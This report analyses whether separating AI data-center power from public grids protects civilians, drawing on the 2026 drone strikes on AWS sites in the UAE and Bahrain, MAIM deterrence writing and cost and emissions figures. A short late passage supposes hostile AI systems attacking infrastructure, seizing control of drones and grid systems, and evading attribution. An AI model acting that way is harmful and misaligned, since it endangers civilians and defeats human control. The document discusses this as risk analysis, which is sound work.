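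This makes the area beside a nuclear plant a poor location for a data center that might become a target. An attack that damaged only the servers would not release radiation, but if the damage spread to the grid connection or the plant itself, operators could have to cool the reactor with fewer safety systems. NRC emergency plans for large reactors cover direct exposure within about 10 miles and contaminated food and water within about 50 miles. Most people in those areas would have no connection to the data center. Damage beside a gas plant like Freestone could cause a fire and a power cut, but it would not release radiation.

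Newer reactors could reduce this problem. In 2023 the NRC certified NuScale's design for a small reactor that can cool itself without electricity, and exempted the design from the requirement for outside power circuits. A reactor of this kind could in principle run off-grid, although it would still contain radioactive fuel.

A reactor has to stop for refueling and repairs. US reactors produce about 92 percent of their maximum output over a year. A campus with one reactor that was available 92 percent of the time would need another source of power for about 29 days a year. That gives the owner a strong reason to add gas turbines, more reactors or a grid connection.

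### Which reactors are dedicated to data centers?

No commercial-scale reactor built solely for an AI data center appears to be operating or under construction in December 2026. The existing projects are mostly older plants on the public grid, along with plans for new ones:

| Project | Status | How the data center gets its power |
|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna, for Amazon | Reactors operating | Public grid under the current agreement |
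| Crane, for Microsoft | Restart expected in 2027 | Public grid |
| Comanche Peak, for Amazon | Reactors operating; campus proposed | Directly from the plant, if Texas approves |
| Blue Energy's project with Crusoe | Planned | Gas first, with small reactors later |

Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* links three US reactor restarts, including Crane and totaling 2.25 GW, to AI. All three plants supplied the public grid before they closed, and restarting them adds to the public supply without separating any data center from the grid.

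Some smaller projects have reached construction. Aalo Atomics broke ground in Idaho in 2025 on an experimental 10 MW reactor, with a data center planned beside it. The reactor would be a dedicated supply, but it would provide only 1 percent of the power a 1,000 MW campus needs. In Tennessee, Google has agreed to support a 50 MW Kairos Power reactor that will supply the Tennessee Valley Authority's public grid.

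Larger projects may start with gas. Blue Energy, the manufacturer GE Vernova and the data-center developer Crusoe plan to pair gas turbines with small reactors, partly to make the reactors easier to finance, according to *Blue Energy, GE Vernova Advance ‘Gas Bridge’ Model to Unlock Nuclear Finance* (Patel, 2026). Until the reactors are running, such a campus would depend on gas as other off-grid sites do.

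New reactors can also be delayed in the same grid-connection queue as other projects. Oklo, a reactor developer, plans a 750 MW project in Virginia that combines several technologies. Oklo said that missing PJM's current round of connection studies would delay the project by at least 18 months, but FERC rejected its request to reinstate the project (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

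## What did civilians lose when data centers in the Gulf were struck in 2026?

People in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) lost access to banking, payment, delivery and ride-hailing apps after Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers there in March 2026. It is not known whether the strikes also cut off anyone's electricity. The documented harm came from the loss of computing services, which civilians depend on no matter how a data center gets its power.

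### What Amazon confirmed and what Iran claimed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at targets in neighboring states, according to Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, has one group of data centers in the UAE and another in Bahrain, which it calls regions. Each region has several availability zones, separate sites that can take over from one another. The UAE region has three. The dates below come mostly from the public log in which AWS reported problems to its customers:

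| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, about 4:30 p.m. in the UAE | Objects hit a data center and started a fire, and the first UAE zone lost power | AWS |
| March 2, about 10 a.m. in the UAE | A second UAE zone and one Bahrain zone lost power | AWS |
| By March 24 | Nearby drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again | AWS, without confirming direct damage |
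| April 1 | A fire broke out at a company's site in Bahrain after an Iranian attack | Bahrain's interior ministry, without naming the company |
| April 30 | The whole Bahrain region was unavailable, and the UAE region was unreliable | AWS |
| September 15 | AWS gave up on restoring data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone | AWS |

AWS at first mentioned only "objects." According to The Stack, it confirmed that they were drones nearly 36 hours after it first reported a disruption. AWS said drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and another had hit near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it.

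Most accounts date all three strikes to March 1. AWS's log shows the second UAE zone and the Bahrain zone failing the next morning, but it doesn't include the times of those strikes. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two researchers at the British defense think tank RUSI, places the UAE strikes before sunrise. This may be a time-zone mistake, since AWS gave the time of the first strike as 4:30 a.m. US Pacific time, which was 4:30 p.m. in the UAE.

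The later events in Bahrain are less certain. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports that AWS confirmed the March disruption but did not confirm direct damage, and that Amazon attributed the disruption only to "the ongoing conflict." According to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026), the link between AWS and the April fire comes from one unnamed person who spoke to the Financial Times. AWS has since said it lost a second Bahrain zone in April, which fits that account. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) called the disruption temporary, but AWS's Bahrain region was still out of service in mid-November.

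The Fars News Agency claimed that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site in March to identify the site's role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. AWS declined to comment on this claim, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft facilities, but Microsoft denied any hits or outages.

RUSI's researchers think it highly likely that Iran deliberately hit the UAE sites, because its drones are accurate enough to hit a building that large and its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise. They also think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the US or Israeli military used those sites. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) found no public information on whether the data centers contributed to military operations (*Clouds of war*, 2026).

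### Did the city lose power, or only the data centers?

AWS described each outage as a "localized power issue." After the first strike, firefighters cut the electricity to the data center and its generators while they fought the fire, so the servers would have stopped even if the public grid was working.

This also explains why backup power didn't keep the site running, since it isn't safe to power a burning building from generators. AWS then had to wait for permission to restore power, and it later said it also had to repair the buildings and their cooling and power systems.

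No source establishes whether homes or businesses near the sites lost electricity, even briefly. AWS did not mention the public supply. Just Security's analysis refers to "power outages" without saying where they were, and it may mean only those inside the data centers. In its incident report, *AWS*, the data company and AWS customer Snowflake blamed a power outage "at a primary data center."

The indirect evidence on whether civilians lost electricity is also weak. The third UAE zone kept running, but it could have done so on its own generators. News reports describe people who couldn't use their apps and don't mention power cuts, but a short neighborhood power cut could easily go unreported in a week of missile attacks. Outage records from the local utilities would show whether any occurred.

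The strikes are also a poor test of how a grid responds to a sudden loss of load, because Amazon hasn't published how much power the sites were using.

The computers in the UAE stopped because of damage and firefighting at the data centers, regardless of what was happening on the public grid. In Virginia in July 2026, by contrast, the fault was on the public grid and the computers kept running.

### Banks, payments and rides

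Three large banks reported outages after the March strikes: Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank. So did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, the ride-hailing platform Careem, and Snowflake, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). People also had trouble with food-delivery apps. Government bodies also relied on the damaged services, The National (2026) reports.

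Some of the harm may have reached other countries. Abuwasel, a lawyer who practices in the UAE courts, writes, without giving a number, that many affected companies had no real presence in the Middle East and didn't know their computing ran through the region.

It is unclear how long the banks, the payment companies and Careem were out of action. Companies that sell software to other businesses left better records:

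- Snowflake warned customers that they might be unable to sign in, run queries or manage data, and that AWS expected repairs to take a day or more.
- Securiti, which manages data-privacy records, announced on March 10 that it had reconnected to its main UAE database for customers' consent records (in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026)). This was more than eight days after the first strike.
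- MongoDB, a database company, reported on March 26 that its Bahrain databases might not work normally, and by April 1 that they were not working at all. It marked the incident "resolved" in September, but explained in the same post that the problem was continuing and that it only wanted to tidy its status page (in MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026)).

AWS's own recovery has taken much longer. In mid-November its log still marked more than 100 services in the UAE as disrupted. But AWS says most customers have since restarted their operations in other regions, so people went without their apps for less time than the log suggests. A bank that moved its systems to Europe, for example, could have had its app working again before the damaged data center was repaired.

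Some customers lost data permanently. AWS has not said how many, or what kind of data they lost. In Bahrain, customers had about a month between the first damage and the loss of the second zone, and AWS says most moved out in that time. Customers with data only in the first UAE zone had no such warning.

None of these accounts describes a death or injury caused by the loss of computing. That doesn't rule one out, since Just Security's analysts wrote in March that the full extent of the disruption was not yet known. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, warn that data centers can also run software for hospitals, transport, electricity and water desalination, but they give no evidence that the Gulf strikes stopped any of these. They report that the World Health Organization suspended its logistics hub in Dubai, stranding medical supplies, but the cause was closed airspace and sea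 lanes rather than the loss of data centers.

The law of war forbids an attack on a military target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. According to analysis in Just Security, an attacker must count foreseeable indirect harm, such as illness or death after a hospital loses vital services, but not mere inconvenience. Trouble accessing a bank account would count only if it led to physical harm such as severe hunger. Such indirect harm is hard to foresee because outsiders rarely know which services a data center runs.

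### Why three zones were not enough

AWS's backup system mostly worked for the first 17 hours, when only one UAE zone was down. AWS reported that customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected during that time. Serious problems began when a second zone failed.

An example shows why losing the second zone was so much worse. Suppose each of three zones can handle 100 units of work and normally handles 60, for a total workload of 180. If one zone fails, the other two can take over by handling 90 each. If two fail, the last zone can handle only 100 of the 180 units, and the other 44 percent of the work cannot run. To survive the loss of two zones, each zone would normally have to use no more than a third of its capacity, which means buying three times as much equipment as the work requires.

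AWS designed its main storage service, S3, to survive the total loss of one zone, but errors rose sharply once two were down. Newly stored files soon became readable again, but full access to older files required repairs to the damaged buildings.

Databases can stop even when one copy survives. Many keep a copy in each zone and accept a change only if a majority of the copies confirm it, which prevents two disconnected copies from recording different bank balances. If two of three copies are lost, the last one can't form a majority. MongoDB's databases work this way, and the company told customers that adding copies in another region could get their databases running again.

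The damage also made it harder for customers to leave. For a time, nobody could start new servers anywhere in the UAE region, including in the undamaged zone. The website and command-line tools that customers use to control their systems were failing too. (By September AWS was listing the third zone among those affected, without explaining what had happened to it.)

Engineers usually plan for zones to fail separately, because a fire or a broken cable rarely affects two sites in the same week. A military attack can deliberately damage several. Distance was the protection that worked in the Gulf. MongoDB expected customers who also had copies in another region to notice little or nothing.

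Some organizations were not free to keep copies of their data abroad. Abuwasel notes that governments increasingly require sensitive public-sector data to stay in the country, and that companies bidding for government contracts often have to store their data locally too. If all the backups are in the damaged region, the data may be lost, and an emergency transfer abroad may be illegal. RUSI's researchers think the strikes challenge the idea that keeping data at home makes it safer. They cite Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services while under Russian attack, and Estonia's "data embassy," which keeps copies of state data in another country.

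### Would separate electricity have helped?

A private power plant would not have prevented these outages. If each Amazon site had been completely off-grid, with its own gas turbines, the drones would still have damaged the buildings, and the water used to fight the fires would still have caused more damage. Firefighters would have had the same reason to shut off the turbines as they had to shut off the generators, and the banking apps would have failed at the same moment.

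Data centers can fail like this in peacetime too. Moffet and Travers mention a 2021 fire at a data center in Strasbourg, France, that took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. An independent power supply would not have brought those pages back either.

Separate wires might have reduced any loss of power to nearby homes, but there is no evidence that the strikes caused such a loss. The documented harm would have been the same with separate wires.

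### Would losing a gigawatt AI campus be different?

A strike on a gigawatt AI campus could do more harm to the grid than the Gulf strikes did, but less immediate harm to everyday services. Stargate UAE, a campus under construction in Abu Dhabi, is due to reach 5 GW. A sudden loss of all that load would be well above the 3.2 GW that ERCOT considers safe in Texas, though the UAE's grid has its own limit.

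The effect on services depends on whether the campus is used for training or inference. Training builds a new AI model and can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, on other chips, to answer users' requests.

| Type of site | What stops | Who notices first | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud data center | Databases, websites and apps | Customers of banks, shops and public agencies | Copies in another region |
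| Campus used for training | Work on a future model | The AI company | Saved progress stored somewhere else |
| Campus that answers requests | Chatbots and the AI features in other products | Users, possibly in many countries | Spare chips at other sites |

Losing a training campus would do civilians the least immediate harm, because they could go on using the company's existing models. If the company had a copy of its saved progress elsewhere, it could resume the training run once it found other chips. Without that copy, it could lose months of work.

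A campus that answers requests is more like a cloud data center, but its work is easier to move. A finished model is a set of files that the company can copy to every site it owns, whereas the law may require a bank's records to stay in one country. Another site can take over the requests if it has enough free chips.

Very large campuses make that harder. Suppose a company has 4,000 MW of computing for its users and normally uses 80 percent of it, or 3,200 MW. If it has twenty sites of 200 MW, it can lose four and still answer every request at normal load. If it has four campuses of 1,000 MW, losing one leaves 3,000 MW and about 6 percent of requests unanswered, and losing two leaves 2,000 MW and almost 38 percent unanswered.

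The company could make up the difference by pausing its training and using the training chips to serve its customers. If it lost a training campus, it could instead take chips away from users to keep a new model on schedule. The same chips can often do both jobs, so a campus that only trains models this year may be handling millions of requests next year.

A campus built for a single AI company probably hosts few bank accounts or payment systems, so losing it would be unlikely to repeat what happened in the UAE. Outsiders can't easily check this, because cloud companies don't publish which customers use which buildings. RUSI's researchers say most governments don't know in detail which of their critical services depend on which data centers.

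AI and everyday services are also becoming harder to separate. AWS's list of services disrupted in both the UAE and Bahrain includes Bedrock, which lets companies build AI models into their products, and SageMaker, which they use to train and run models. AWS has not said who was relying on them. If a hospital or bank uses an AI model for work it can no longer do by hand, losing the campus that runs the model could hurt civilians as much as losing an ordinary cloud data center.

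## Would separating AI power from the public grid reduce harm to civilians?

Separate power would probably reduce the harm to civilians from any one attack on AI computing. It might also make attacks more likely, because a government has less reason to hold back when a strike won't black out a city. In peacetime, power from the gas plants developers are building for themselves is usually dirtier and more expensive than grid power.

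### Why build AI far from cities?

The best-known argument for keeping AI computing away from civilians comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a technology entrepreneur. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task. A country that built it first might be able to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.

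Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rival states would sabotage such a project rather than accept either outcome. Each country would expect this and so hesitate to race ahead. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to the physical destruction of data centers, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose ways to keep a conflict small. One is an escalation ladder, a known sequence of steps from mild to severe that gives each side time to back down. Another is to build large AI data centers in remote areas. They compare this to city avoidance, the Cold War principle of placing missile silos far from major cities so that a strike on the silos would not also hit the cities.

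City avoidance concerns location, but a remote campus can still share a grid with a city, as the one in New Carlisle does. Applying the principle to electricity is a reasonable inference. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says the sabotage could include strikes on the energy infrastructure that AI training needs. If that infrastructure also supplies homes, an attacker who only wants to stop the AI has a reason to damage the civilian supply, which it would not have if the campus had its own power plant.

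Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, lists building data centers in remote places, away from critical military or civilian infrastructure, among the policies that supporters of MAIM should favor. He argues that sabotage there would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. He writes that people who would rather see the United States win the AI race should instead want hardened data centers and training spread over many sites.

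### What the critics dispute

Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND doubts that anyone could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He recommends mutual promises not to attack each other's AI projects, along with hiding, dispersing and hardening AI sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

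A few huge campuses in the desert are easy to separate from a city's power supply. Hundreds of smaller sites would each be a less valuable target, but many might be in ordinary towns and share substations with homes.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) raises a more serious problem for separation. MIRI, a research institute that favors halting the development of advanced AI, expects sabotage to delay a determined country rather than stop it. The threat of a delay may not be enough to deter a country that could gain world dominance. A rival would probably have to threaten things unrelated to AI, or even general war. In that case, the attacker would be trying to hurt the whole country, and an AI campus's private power plant would do little to protect anyone else.

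Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project. The threat of sabotage makes the riskiest work more costly, and a rival that wants to protect itself has to spend money on defenses instead of research. They also argue that big data centers are hard to put underground because of their size and heat. They oppose heavy hardening because rivals could see it as a drastic escalation. Their reply doesn't return to remote siting, so the exchange leaves open whether remote siting would make an attack more tempting.

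Nobody knows how likely such attacks are. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect a US superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he sees a 60 percent chance of sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. Multiplying these gives about a 42 percent chance that China would both expect this outcome and carry out such sabotage, but the estimates are one person's judgments. He also considers cyberattacks much more likely than missile strikes, and a cyberattack that only corrupted a training run would not threaten anyone's electricity, however the campus got its power.

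### Would a cleaner target be hit more often?

The expected harm to civilians from attacks on a campus is the chance of an attack multiplied by the harm each attack does:

expected harm = chance of attack × harm per attack

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campus sharing its power supply with a city has a 1 percent chance of being attacked in a given year, and that an attack would do 100 units of harm to civilians. The expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit a year. If separation cuts the harm per attack to 10 units, the expected harm falls to 0.1 units a year.

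The chance of attack would have to rise from 1 percent to 10 percent to cancel that gain. In general, the gain disappears when the chance of attack rises by the same factor that the harm falls. If a campus already had a 20 percent chance of being attacked, a tenfold cut in harm would always outweigh the added risk, because the chance of attack can rise at most fivefold.

Two kinds of harm could change this result, which makes separation look very good. An attack can stop computing services that civilians use, even if the data center has separate power. It can also start a wider war. In the table, a war counts as 100,000 units of harm, and each attack has an assumed 1 percent chance of starting one, which adds 1,000 units of expected harm per attack.

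| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Harm per attack, shared power | Harm per attack, separate power | Increase in attacks that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm comes from lost power | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| A fifth of the harm comes from lost computing services | 100 | 28 | 3.6 times |
| Lost power, plus a 1 percent chance of war | 1,100 | 1,010 | 1.09 times |
| The same, but separation halves the chance of war | 1,100 | 510 | 2.2 times |

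In the third row, a 9 percent increase in the chance of attack is enough to cancel the benefit, because nearly all the expected harm comes from war. The fourth row is closer to Delaney's view that remote, separate sites also lower the risk of escalation. Whether separation helps may therefore depend less on how many homes keep their power than on whether the attacked country would respond with more restraint.

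### What would make a government hold back?

Separating data centers from the public grid could make them more acceptable targets, because the law of war requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. An attack on a campus is harder to justify legally if it would black out a city than if the campus is in a desert with its own turbines. Separation therefore removes a legal obstacle for governments that take the law seriously.

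But concern for civilians is probably a small part of what restrains a state. Delaney's reasons why China might not attack are mostly about China's own interests and habits of thought. China would fear retaliation, might expect to catch up anyway, and would have no clear moment to act, and such attacks are far outside current norms. He comes closest to discussing shared infrastructure when he argues that AI is so tied to economic and military power that an attack might look more hostile than the attacker intended. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also emphasize the danger of escalation, which might include a nuclear response, and an off-grid power plant would not remove that danger.

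Iran's strikes in the Gulf hit data centers that served banks and payment companies. This is a further reason to doubt that sharing a building or a grid with civilians protects a data center much, though the evidence comes from only one attacker in one war.

A separate worry is that campuses with dedicated power are attractive targets. The Modern War Institute describes them as concentrating enormous economic and military value in a handful of fixed sites. But most of the attraction comes from the computers, so a grid-supplied campus of the same size would be almost as attractive a target.

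On this evidence, separate power seems unlikely to increase attacks tenfold. A small increase is quite plausible, and would matter a lot if each attack carried a serious risk of war.

### Attackers who don't care about civilians

A government that wants to spare civilians might attack a data-center campus with its own power supply but not one that shares the civilian grid. Separation would then reduce the civilian harm from each attack but make an attack by that government more likely.

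An attacker that wants to stop an AI project and is indifferent to civilians would strike the campus whether or not its power supply was separate from the public grid. In that case, separation would reduce the harm to civilians without making an attack more likely.

Separating AI power from the public grid gives civilians little protection from an attacker that wants to hurt them, because it can attack the grid whether or not any data centers are connected.

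An AI system fighting another AI system might belong in the indifferent group. Wildeford and Delaney raise the possibility that AI systems could become attackers and that nobody could tell who was responsible. Threats of retaliation work poorly against an attacker nobody can identify, and the law of war and public opinion might not restrain an AI.

RAND has run an exercise based on a scenario in which a hostile AI takes control of robots, drones, and the control systems of infrastructure such as water and power supplies. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants gave priority to more resilient infrastructure, fast analysis of AI and cyber threats, and a detailed response plan made before the crisis. These priorities support protecting the grid in advance, but participants did not compare data centers that share the public grid with those that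 have separate power.

The rest of the argument is inference. If an attacker ignores civilian harm, legal rules and appeals for restraint do less to protect civilians, and physical measures matter more. Besides separation, backup power at hospitals, spare transformers, better cyber defenses and well-behaved AI systems would also help. If the attacking AI had already taken over the grid's control systems, homes could lose power even if every data center were off-grid.

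Separation could also increase the risk to civilians. An AI that runs on the public grid has a self-interested reason not to disrupt it, and giving that AI its own power plants would weaken that reason. This is speculative, and no experiment has tested it, but the same concern applies to human attackers, who may hold back from damaging a grid they also depend on.

### What the public loses in peacetime

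Attacks may never come, but the costs of separate power would arrive every year.

The most basic drawback is that separate campuses can't share reserves. Suppose ten off-grid campuses each need four 250 MW generators and install a fifth as a spare. If every generator is out of service 5 percent of the time and the outages are unrelated, each campus is short of power about 2.3 percent of the time, or eight days a year. If the campuses were connected to one another by lines with enough capacity, they could install 46 generators instead of 50, saving 1,000 MW of capacity, and be short of power less than three days a year.

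A full grid connection would also let the campuses' spare generators supply homes on a cold evening, if the rules permitted it and the power lines had the capacity.

Flexible demand is a reason to connect a campus to the public grid only if someone also builds new supply to serve it. Without new supply, a grid-supplied campus that cuts its load by 1,000 MW in a shortage only frees power that an off-grid campus would not have used. If a 1,000 MW plant was added to the grid for the campus, the same cut frees 1,000 MW that would not otherwise have existed.

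Most off-grid plants also do more damage to the climate than average grid power. In *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, Hausfather (2026) compares the two for the equipment developers are installing, counting both carbon dioxide and leaked methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. Piston engines emit about 740 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour, and turbines without a steam stage emit about 705. These rates are 63 to 80 percent higher than the average for grid power in Texas, PJM or the United States as a whole. A 1,000 MW campus running all year on this equipment would emit 6.2 to 6.5 million tonnes, compared with about 3.7 million on average grid power.

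Comparing off-grid power with average grid power favors the grid, since a utility might build a new gas plant to serve a new campus. But the utility would probably choose a combined-cycle plant, which uses waste heat to run a steam turbine and emits only 7 to 10 percent more than the national grid average. Hausfather finds the same for fuel cells. The extra emissions therefore come mostly from the type of machine rather than from being off-grid. The equipment is known for only about 30 percent of planned off-grid capacity, and about 80 percent of that portion will use engines or simple turbines.

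Engines and simple turbines emit 36 to 95 percent more than the local grid in six of the seven data-center regions that Hausfather examined. The exception is Cheyenne, Wyoming, where the grid still gets nearly 60 percent of its power from coal.

People who live near an on-site plant also breathe its exhaust. Clean Energy Group (2026) cites a count of at least 74 planned fossil-fuel plants that would supply US data centers directly and release nearly 160,000 tons of air pollutants and 662 million tons of greenhouse gases. If 30 percent were built, in line with the historical rate for gas projects, and those plants were typical of the group, they would emit about 200 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against these plants, says off-grid data centers tend to build less efficient, dirtier gas plants. Public power plants pollute too, so connecting a campus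 to the grid may move some of the pollution rather than remove it, but a remote plant exposes fewer people whether or not it supplies the grid.

### The case for connecting, and the developers' reply

RMI, a clean-energy research group, wants developers to connect to the grid. In Heatmap News' *What Data Centers Hooking Up to the Grid Means for Clean Energy* (2026), RMI's Jesse Cohen estimates the full cost of on-site gas power at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, potentially 50 to 100 percent more than grid electricity. Rabobank gives the same range for on-site power but estimates grid alternatives at $90 to $95, so the cheapest on-site plants cost only slightly more.

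Developers mostly accept that on-site power costs more, but they say the grid takes too long. Rabobank puts the wait for a connection at 36 to 84 months, while a data center takes 12 to 24 months to build, so a finished building could sit without power for one to six years. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) points out that each month of delay postpones the return on the chips, which are worth far more than the power plant.

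The price of power hardly matters to developers, as a rough calculation shows. A campus using a constant 1,000 MW needs 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At Rabobank's largest price difference, $75 per megawatt-hour, on-site power costs an extra $657 million a year. Cleanview reports that an AI data center can earn as much as $10 to $12 billion per gigawatt. If that is yearly revenue, opening one month earlier could bring in at least $830 million, more than the extra cost of power for a whole year. Revenue isn't profit, but a developer facing a wait of several years can easily justify paying more for on-site power.

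Utilities also ask for large financial guarantees. SemiAnalysis reports that they increasingly want letters of credit, security deposits or a promise to pay for power whether or not the data center uses it. Often the utility pays no penalty if it delivers the power late. But S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) notes that a company with its own plant takes on the cost of building it and the risk that it breaks down.

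RMI's *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026) doesn't dispute that speed is the main obstacle, and argues for making grid connection fast enough that developers no longer need to go around the grid. One of its proposals places new data centers and new clean generation beside existing gas plants, with fast-track approval and safeguards for the grid. RMI estimates that such pairings could supply more than 50 GW of new load, with 88 percent carbon-free energy on average, for less than $200 per megawatt-hour. More than 30 GW of that would cost less than $100 per megawatt-hour, below the entire range for on-site gas. The rest could cost more than on-site gas, so it would need to be faster to build or produce lower emissions to compete.

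A bipartisan permitting deal in Congress could also speed up grid connections, Heatmap News reports, but it would not make developers choose the grid over on-site gas.

The effect on household bills is harder to judge. A campus that brings its own power doesn't need the public to pay for new plants and lines. Clean Energy Group accepts that this could ease pressure on bills, but warns that more competition for natural gas could raise prices. In *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills*, Rissman and Gimon (2026) argue that data centers' independence from the grid will make energy more expensive for homes and businesses.

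How much an off-grid data center adds to gas demand depends on what the grid would have burned to supply it. For a 1,000 MW campus, on-site engines would need about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, while a combined-cycle plant that was 55 percent efficient would need about 145 million. A grid that met part of the demand with wind, solar or nuclear power would need even less. Going off-grid therefore increases gas demand in most cases, but by less than a comparison with no data center would suggest. Households could still pay less overall than if the data center connected to the grid and the utility spread the costs of the connection over everyone's bills.

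### Can a campus stay on the grid and still do less harm?

Most of the protection that civilians would get from separate power may be available without giving up the grid. The invented example can be extended to show this. Suppose the 100 units of harm from an attack on a shared campus consist of 10 from damage to the neighborhood, 40 from the loss of a shared substation, 20 from disturbances that spread through the grid, and 30 from lost computing services. Suppose also that each measure removes nine-tenths of the harm it addresses:

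| Change to the campus | What it addresses | Harm left per attack (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100 |
| Off-grid power only | Shared substation, grid disturbances | 46 |
| Remote site with its own substation | Neighborhood, shared substation | 55 |
| Clean disconnection and ride-through | Grid disturbances | 82 |
| Civilian services moved to other sites | Computing services | 73 |
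| All the measures except going off-grid | All four | 10 |

Off-grid power reduces harm more than any other single measure here, but it leaves more than four times as much harm as the other measures do when combined. A different split would change the ranking. For instance, if the campus only trained AI models, it would have few civilian services to move, and off-grid power would do better.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend **remote siting**, and developers are already moving toward rural areas. Distance protects people from fire, blast and engine exhaust. A remote campus on the public grid still shares the city's grid frequency, so it also needs good electrical protection.

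Clean disconnection keeps a problem at a damaged campus from spreading to its neighbors. It also allows a compromise if the campus has its own plant. The campus could share its reserves with the public in normal times and switch to islanded operation when a crisis seemed likely. The grid operator would then need to replace any power the plant had been exporting. A rival might see the switch as preparation for war, and in a surprise attack the switch would come too late. No government appears to have adopted such a policy for wartime, although the Texas rules for co-located campuses already require a similar change of supply within 30 minutes.

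**Ride-through** would keep nearby undamaged data centers connected, so the grid would lose one campus instead of a whole cluster. It's the easiest of these measures to justify, because accidents like the one in Virginia in July 2026 make it worthwhile even if nobody attacks a data center.

**Moving civilian services** addresses the harm that people in the Gulf experienced. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* calls the damage there moderate and the disruption extensive. Some countries are considering smaller, distributed data centers to avoid collateral damage, according to a Rest of World article quoted in *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*.

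Separation may also make some attacks less likely. A legal scholar told The Intercept (2026) that once a data center effectively contributes to military action, the whole building can count as a military target under the dominant legal view. A bank that stores its records there is then at risk because of another customer's military work. UNIDIR treats as an open question whether the law requires countries to keep civilian and military data centers physically separate. Doing so would make it harder to justify attacking the civilian sites but easier to justify attacking the military ones.

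Some governments may prefer to harden the campus itself. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not reliably stop a sustained drone attack or protect the surrounding power supply. If the campus is well defended and the public grid is not, attackers could have more reason to target the grid. In that case, off-grid power has an advantage over the other measures, because damaging the public grid would no longer be a direct way to stop the AI.
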